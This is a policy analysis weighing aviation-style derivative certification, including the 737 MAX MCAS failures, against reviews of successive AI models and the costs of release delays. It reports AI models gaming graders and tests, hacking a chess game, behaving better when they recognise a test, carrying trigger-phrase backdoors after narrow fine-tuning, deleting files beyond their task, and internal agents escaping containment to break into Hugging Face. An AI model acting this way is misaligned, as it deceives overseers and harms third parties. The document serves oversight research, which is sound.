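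Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review that starts before the model is finished, as Salvador proposed, though OpenAI still decides what the assessors can see. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and rules on each request for further access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish its findings about that model. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

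Conversations with staff are also restricted. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees are valuable because they tell assessors what the assessments have missed.

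Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but argues the programme falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

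The restrictions on interviews look hard to justify for a safety review. If a Boeing mechanic told an FAA engineer about a cracked part, the engineer would not need Boeing's confirmation before acting. Limits on publishing are easier to defend, as long as someone with the power to act sees the full findings. At OpenAI, a committee of the foundation's board has that role, and no government body has a comparable right to see the findings.

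Some embedded assessments also take longer than the interval between releases. Apollo's four months are about one and a half times OpenAI's average interval between flagships, and METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were longer than the company's 65-day average. Some models will probably have successors by the time their assessors report.

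## Whether evidence about one model holds for the next

A review that finishes after the developer has replaced the model is still useful if its findings apply to the successor. Aviation's derivative method also depends on earlier findings carrying over, because a regulator can safely skip most of a second examination only if most of what the first one established is still true. Some of what had been established about earlier Boeing 737s was not true of the 737 MAX.

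### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) counts the MAX as the twelfth derivative of the original 737. According to GAO, the FAA accepted Boeing's assessment that the MAX derived from the previous generation, the 737 Next Generation (NG). Certification therefore concentrated on what was new, including the engines, the structure that held them, and flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

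Boeing needed MCAS because the engines, which were larger than the NG's and sat further forward, generated lift that tended to push the nose higher when it was already high. MCAS countered this without any command from the pilots, by moving the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down.

In Boeing's original design, MCAS acted only in steep, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never fly. It needed two signals, a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing found that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speeds, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the stabiliser has less effect in slower air. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now set MCAS off soon after take-off, and MCAS could act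 again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

In 2019 an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), spent about five months examining the case. In the letter that opens the team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that MCAS had evolved from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one, and suggested that poor communication might be one reason nobody dealt with the consequences. According to a passage quoted in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019), the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated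 MCAS as a complete function. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) summarises the team's view that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.

A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing 157. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that in both crashes MCAS had pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

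### Old evidence in a new aircraft

Some of the evidence from earlier 737s was accurate but had different implications for the MAX. The NG also had angle-of-attack sensors, and a faulty one mostly caused false warnings and unreliable instrument readings. On the MAX, Boeing had connected the sensors to a system that could push the aircraft towards the ground if one was faulty. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had previously flown on a 737-900ER, an NG model. A safety record for that sensor would have been little use to anyone who didn't know about the new system.

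Boeing also relied on old assumptions about pilots. It expected them to treat an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency with a familiar procedure, and to respond within about four seconds. On the NG, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric motor from driving the nose further down. Boeing disabled that feature on the MAX while MCAS was acting, so this natural reaction no longer helped. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

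The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It found that the rule worked well for separate changes but poorly for the cumulative effect of many changes, interactions between systems, and pilots' responses. The rule did not require an analysis of every interaction across the whole aircraft.

The House committee's Democratic staff went further, arguing that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules proved the system was fundamentally flawed. The derivative method was probably only partly to blame. A full certification would also have had to examine MCAS, which was new to the 737, and could have failed in the same way if Boeing had strengthened the software without updating the documents. Experts likewise told the Special Committee that a new type certificate would not have made the MAX safer. But the derivative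 method did make it easier to assume that pilots and procedures from the NG would be adequate for the MAX.

Defenders of the method can also point to decades of safe derivatives. The Special Committee notes that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019, and many of those passengers were flying in derivatives. Better training and air traffic control also helped, and the figures exclude both MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines. Still, the record would look much worse if evidence from earlier versions were generally unreliable. But the exceptions can be severe. The MAX had two fatal crashes in well under a million flights, while JATR gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

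### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which dealt with several of these failures directly. Under the provisions reproduced by CustomsMobile, the FAA had to write rules that would make a manufacturer:

- list all the new systems and planned changes it knows of in a single document when it applies for an amended certificate;
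- assess how each significant change could affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times;
- update that assessment after every further significant change, and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it.

FAA staff must review each assessment and update. If these rules had been in force in 2016, Boeing would have had to reassess MCAS when it raised the system's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but only if the FAA knew about the increase and judged it significant.

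Congress also told the FAA to start revising the changed product rule within two years and finish within three. The FAA had to require whole-aircraft reviews throughout certification and consider barring amendments to type certificates past a certain age. It also had to decide to what extent certain features should rule out an amended certificate. One such feature, which closely resembles MCAS, is software that keeps an aircraft aerodynamically stable when earlier derivatives did not need it.

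The FAA revised its general rules on safety assessments for large aircraft in August 2024. For the 737 MAX, it convened an independent board of aircraft, systems and flight-test specialists to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time they indicate a high angle. GAO expected the FAA to use such boards more often for new designs.

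### Narrow training with wide effects

Boeing could have traced the effects of a stronger MCAS by examining the whole aircraft. Even a careful developer may not know where to look for the effects of a change to a language model. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, provides the clearest demonstration. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them, then asked it about other subjects.

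The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave seriously objectionable answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave a bored user dangerous advice, though none of the fine-tuning examples concerned enslavement or boredom. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a longer list of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

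Two variations matter for anyone designing a review. In one, the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not give hostile answers, even though the code was the same, so a regulator could not have predicted the effect from the code alone. In the other, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved on other subjects when the phrase was in the prompt, and almost never otherwise. A reviewer who repeated all the old tests without knowing the phrase would have seen no change.

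Later researchers found similar effects with less training data or milder faults. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the data was enough to make models dishonest on other subjects. Another experiment, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, used 8,993 tasks that a model could cheat on. After training on tasks where cheating did little harm, the model also cheated much more on tasks where cheating did serious harm.

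Fine-tuning does not affect every model equally. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests with about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to cheat. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried the habit of cheating over to new problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did. A developer therefore can't assume that a training method that was harmless on one base model will be harmless on the next.

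No developer would deliberately train a commercial model on sabotaged code, which limits what these experiments show about ordinary updates. But reinforcement learning can reward cheating by accident if the scoring program has a loophole. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

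### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users is the best-documented case of an ordinary update going wrong. OpenAI had already made several major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. On 25 April 2025 it released another, which it didn't announce in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Users soon found that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged people to act on impulse or anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

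OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings may have favoured agreeable answers.

This closely parallels JATR's criticism that the changed product rule handled individual changes well but not their combined effect. A reviewer who approved each of OpenAI's changes separately could have approved the whole update. Testing the finished version was necessary, but it wasn't enough because OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The company then said it would add such tests and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

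### Two stages of one training run

The fault in GPT-4o was at least easy to see once people used the model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a change that ordinary tests might miss. They wanted to know whether a model behaves well because its developer wants it to or because it expects a good score. Both motives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader (the automated process that scores the model's answers) rewards what the developer wants.

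The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took an early and a late checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run that built up o3's abilities. Neither had been through safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 trials.

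| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the right-hand condition, where the test made it obvious that honesty would score well, broken promises fell from 24 per cent at the early checkpoint to 9 per cent at the late one. A reviewer using that test might have recorded an improvement in honesty, when the model had become much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. Both the early checkpoint's results and a repeat of the same test on the late checkpoint would have been a poor guide to the late checkpoint's honesty.

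The late checkpoint was not a commercial product, and safety training might have changed the result. The invented documents themselves also affected behaviour, since both conditions made the early checkpoint more honest. But the trend also appeared across 14 sets of coding tasks, where the checkpoints increasingly favoured the grader over users or developers, though more strongly in some sets than others. Training changed their behaviour comparatively little when the choice did not involve the grader.

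### Comparing released models

Differences between released models can be just as large. The research group Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 per cent of 123 runs. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's later model o3 hacked it in 88 per cent of runs.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, lets readers compare related models on the same tests. Its cheating test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from the tracker and from Faisal.

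| Models | Relationship | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Same generation | 0.8% and 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Same generation | 8.0% and 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Earlier and later version | 14.1% and 4.1% |

A regulator that had tested only GPT-6.2 Astra would have made a good guess about Sol. If it had tested only Gemini 4 Neon, it would have underestimated Hydrogen's cheating by more than half. Claude Opus 5's results would have made Opus 5.5 look worse than it was. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but Opus 5's score is well outside the range for Opus 5.5, which is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. It is hard to tell from the names how much training the models share, so the table cannot show whether models with the same base model behave more alike.

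The choice of test also affects how similar two models look. Gray Swan reports the same cheating rate, 4.1 per cent, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a different, unfinished benchmark and found that Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2.

The same post suggests why scores for older and newer models may not be comparable. The author took a task that Fable models often cheat on and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a low score for Fable 5.2 on a test it can recognise as a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same score would have been for Fable 5.1.

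### The evidence for continuity

Other things change slowly enough to predict. In March 2025, METR reported that leading models' time horizons on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. If the seven-month doubling continued, a model released three and a half months later would have a time horizon of a little over three hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released at that point, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a margin of error that easily included the forecast.

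A regulator could use such a trend to decide how much testing a new version needs. If the model scored near the forecast on quick tests, reviewers would have less reason to suspect a sudden jump. But because the trend averages many tasks, it would not reveal a large improvement in one dangerous capability. It also depends on tests that still work, and METR's hardly worked for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some behaviour is also steady from version to version. In July 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published a study of how often models broke the rules in its hacking tests. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts (14.1 per cent), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6 per cent), according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Chance could explain the differences. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cheating, so the true rates could be higher. However,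 GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was exceptional on METR's tasks, so stable behaviour on one set of tasks does not guarantee it on another.

Safeguards may carry over from one model to the next better than behaviour does, because a developer can use the same ones for several models, as Anthropic did with its biology safeguards for Fable 5 and 5.1. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get round the safeguards on biological weapons succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 3.3 per cent with Sol. For chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4 and 2.3 per cent. These results are consistent with shared safeguards, though similar training could also explain them.

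A filter that runs as a separate program is the nearest thing in AI to an unchanged aircraft part. The developer can show that the program hasn't changed, so its earlier test results still hold for the same text. But an unchanged part can be unsafe in a new system, as the angle-of-attack sensor was. A new model might answer in a code that the old one couldn't write and the filter can't decode.

### Why engineers can trace a change

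An aircraft engineer can rule out an effect on an unchanged part by checking the drawings for anything that connects it to the change. The list of affected areas can still be wrong, as it was for MCAS, but other engineers can check it for omissions against the same drawings.

A language model has parts too, such as layers, but they do not correspond to subjects or kinds of behaviour. Training works by nudging each weight in the direction that improves the answers to the training examples, and other behaviours depend on many of the same weights. For small changes, the effect on anything else the model does is roughly:

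*Change in another behaviour ≈ sum over all weights of (change in the weight × sensitivity of that behaviour to the weight)*

Engineers know that most of the equivalent sensitivities in an aircraft are effectively zero, whereas few are exactly zero in a model, which may have hundreds of billions of weights. The individual effects often nearly cancel out, which is why most updates leave most behaviour much as it was, but the developer can't establish that they cancel for every possible request. It can calculate or test the effect for any request it thinks of, but it can miss a change that appears only in requests it didn't think of, such as those containing Betley and colleagues' trigger phrase.

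Research on the internal workings of models may narrow this gap. In 2025 OpenAI researchers studied models that had become broadly hostile after narrow fine-tuning. They found an internal pattern of activity that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and helped to predict which models would misbehave. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. A regulator could ask a developer to check for known patterns of this kind after every update, but the check would not give a complete description of the model, since it would detect only faults that somebody had already learned to recognise.

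### What could carry over

A system for certifying derivative AI models could still reuse a good deal of evidence if the regulator distinguished between what it had learned about the developer, about the tests and about the model itself.

| Evidence from the earlier review | Would it carry over? | Fresh evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's security and procedures | Yes, until they change | Whether the new model can get past the monitoring |
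| Test tasks, and how well people do without AI | Yes, if the tasks are still secret and hard enough | Whether the new model recognises the tests |
| The model had a dangerous ability | Yes, as a presumption | None, unless the developer says the ability is gone |
| The model lacked a dangerous ability | Only to a model that is no more capable in that area | New capability tests for any other model |
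| An outside filter blocked dangerous answers | Partly | New attacks on the filter and model together |
| The model was honest and did not cheat | No | Behaviour tests on the final version |

Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability is more likely to hold for the next version than evidence that it lacks one. If one version could help someone build a weapon, it is prudent to assume that its successor can too, but a few more weeks of training may give a successor that ability even if the earlier version lacked it.

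A cheaper or weaker model needs its own behaviour tests, even if a stronger model from the same company has passed a full review. Its lack of skill may make some dangers less likely, but it does not ensure good behaviour. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs in Gray Swan's test, more than any other model tested.

The regulator would also have to tie every result to an exact version of the model. A developer that trained the model further after the tests would have to repeat at least the behaviour tests, just as the 2020 law makes a manufacturer update its safety assessment after each significant change. This would be inconvenient for a developer that adjusts its model until the day of release, but it could avoid most of the repeat testing by freezing the weights earlier.

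The evidence that goes out of date fastest is often the quickest to replace, because tests of cheating or honesty can be automated and most of the slow work of building them does not have to be repeated. Trials with human volunteers and skilled attacks on safeguards are expensive exceptions. A regulator could reserve those for versions that are noticeably better at the relevant skill or whose safeguards the developer has changed.

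## What a delay costs and what a release gate misses

A regulator that reuses old evidence still needs some time for each new version. Developers can object that even a few weeks is too long, because a leading model may not stay in the lead much longer than that.

### Seven weeks in the lead

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If only one developer had to wait for a review, it would lose this much of a 49-day lead:

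| Review time | Share of the lead lost | Time left in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 35 days |
| 30 days | 61% | 19 days |
| 90 days | 184% | None, because a better model would have come out 41 days earlier |

These would be serious losses, but if a law delayed every developer equally, each model would still get its seven weeks, only later.

Reviews of unequal length could still change the order in which companies release their models. If one company's review took 20 days and its rival's took 45, the 25-day difference would be about half of a typical lead. Developers therefore have more to fear from an unpredictable review than from a slow one. A regulator could protect the order by announcing every decision on day 30, even if it finished the review sooner, but some companies would then wait longer than necessary.

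A delay that applied equally to all developers would mainly hurt users, who would wait longer for better models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 30-day delay would leave users about 1.2 points behind and a 90-day delay about 3.5. GPT-5.4 scored 2.4 points more than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released 84 days earlier, so a 90-day review would keep the public roughly one flagship model behind. Nobody has a good estimate of what an index point is worth to a hospital or a software company.

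The added delay may also be shorter than the review. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. A 30-day review that began at the start of those six weeks might have added no delay, as long as Anthropic didn't change the model much afterwards.

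GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, mostly because of data protection law. Europeans had to wait for the top-ranked model only once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU as a web app 71 days late, although European programmers could build on it from the first day. The study does not estimate what the delays cost.

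### The lead over Chinese developers

A review in the United States would also shorten the country's lead over developers who don't have to wait for it. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions:

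*Chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − task's difficulty))*

CAISI used the results to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty, then compared the trend lines of the best American and Chinese models. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that weren't public.

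Estimates for open-weight models, which anyone can download, are lower. Epoch AI put them four months behind closed models on average in the first months of 2026. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The next table subtracts the review time from each gap, assuming that the trailing developers face no delay of their own.

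| Estimate | Gap now | Gap after a 30-day review | Gap after a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023–25 average (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | 8 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's choice of tests | 2 months | 1 month | Behind by 1 month |
| Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Open-weight models, hacking only (AISI) | 4–7 months | 3–6 months | 1–4 months |

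On these figures, the United States could still stay ahead of China with a 30-day review, and probably with a 90-day one. A six-month review would use up most of its lead in what companies sell. That loss would not grow with each model, as long as developers kept working on successors during the review. The lead in what companies have built, which may matter more to a government, would barely change.

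These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's four-month gap for open-weight models is also a gap of eight index points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that new models arrive in jumps, so a lagging model rarely has the same score as an older leader. Measuring from the next model above or below can understate or overstate the gap. Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead, such as the 2.7 per cent in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), but a small difference in score can still take months to close.

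Forecasts differ too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that with each new generation, open models had taken half as long to catch up. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the gap would vanish on 3 December 2026. The same exercise on 18 tests showed the gap holding steady at just under five months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). A law that tied its review time to the gap would need a new estimate at least every year.

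### Defenders who have to wait

Computer security is probably the most urgent benefit that a review could delay. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A 90-day wait for access would have left those flaws open to anyone else who found them.

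But the partners had access without a general release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mozilla used the same model to fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public could use it. A regulator could allow this kind of restricted access during a review. Wider access might not have helped much at first, because Anthropic found that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the slow part.

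Landolt and colleagues argue that defenders do better if they get a model before attackers do. In their account, a defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the published repair. If both sides get a new model on the same day, the attacker still has the shorter task. In the paper's simulations, giving defenders early access reduced attacks. The inputs are weak, however, because a panel of language models estimated how much AI speeds up each step.

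Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the case against holding models back. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a model or find a substitute, while a small hospital has to wait. In Commey's model, the chance that a group has found a substitute after *t* years is:

*1 − e^(−rate × t)*

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year, and ordinary defenders at 0.70. After 90 days, 21 per cent of the attackers and 16 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute. Attackers would be slightly ahead, but most would still not have one, so Commey's objection is much stronger against withholding a model for years than against a review lasting weeks. Amateur attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, would gain the most from an immediate release.

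In the same model, early access helps if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose repairs take 60 days on average, with some much quicker and others much slower. If attackers find a substitute at Commey's rate, defenders would finish in time 38 per cent of the time with a public release after 30 days, and 71 per cent with one after 90. For an AI model that is good at hacking, a longer wait could make the public safer, provided that the right defenders had early access.

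None of this settles how long developers should delay releasing a model. Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and each was best under some assumptions. Commey assumed how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes, because nobody has measured those rates.

The harms that a review might prevent are even harder to estimate. In principle, a review is worth its cost if:

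*fall in the chance of a serious harm × size of the harm > days of added delay × value of a day's access*

Suppose that a day's access to a new flagship model is worth $10 million to its users. A 30-day delay would cost them $300 million, and the review would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $30 billion disaster by one percentage point. These numbers are invented, and no good estimate exists for either the value of a day's access or the reduction in risk. Any claim that a month's review is clearly worthwhile, or clearly not, therefore depends on guesses about at least those two numbers.

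### Models at work before release

A release review also cannot prevent harm that a model does before its release. The best-documented case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so no release review would have examined it.

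The agents gained unintended internet access on 26 May, during training. OpenAI staff noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand its extent. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 July and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, 55 days after the first unintended access. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

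The intrusion came from a safety test for which OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A regulator that required such tests before approving a model would cause developers to run more of them, so it would also need rules for containing the models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

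GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, in the same month the government cleared it for broad release. Its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. Officials would have learned little from approving the public version, which had its safeguards on, about what the model might do inside OpenAI with weaker safeguards.

A release gate does not cover how a developer uses a model before release. This is much less of a problem for aviation regulators, because an uncertified 777X cannot carry paying passengers. An unreleased model can already be writing its developer's software and helping to build its successor. If OpenAI finished a new flagship model every 81 days and each waited 90 days for approval, its staff would normally have the successor before the public got the original.

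A delay therefore hurts an AI developer less than it hurts Boeing. But a delay also means that the most capable models would spend more of their useful life inside the company, where only the developer can see them. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised deployment, including internal use, first among the challenges for an approval system.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposed that companies test models for scheming (secretly pursuing aims that their developers don't share) before using them internally. A regulator could require such tests, much as the FAA requires an experimental certificate before a prototype flies. That would cover cases like the Hugging Face incident better, but it would make delays more damaging. If employees could not use a model until the regulator approved it, each wait could slow work on the next model, and the lead over foreign developers could shrink with every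 generation.

### Stolen weights and foreign releases

A model can also be stolen before it is approved for release. Acharya and Delaney write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that unreleased models are the first to develop dangerous skills in hacking and biology, which makes them attractive targets. A 90-day review doesn't necessarily make theft more likely, because the weights of a closed model stay secret after release too. But it gives a thief more time to use the model before most defenders have anything as good. There is no reliable estimate of how often such thefts succeed.

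Kimi K3 is a recent example of a foreign release that American approval could not have stopped. The Chinese developer Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British and American institutes published their tests of its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes had no power to block its release, and Moonshot published the weights 11 days after the launch, as Commey records.

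The United States could ban American companies from offering a model like K3, but that would take a useful tool away from defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own computers to help fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).
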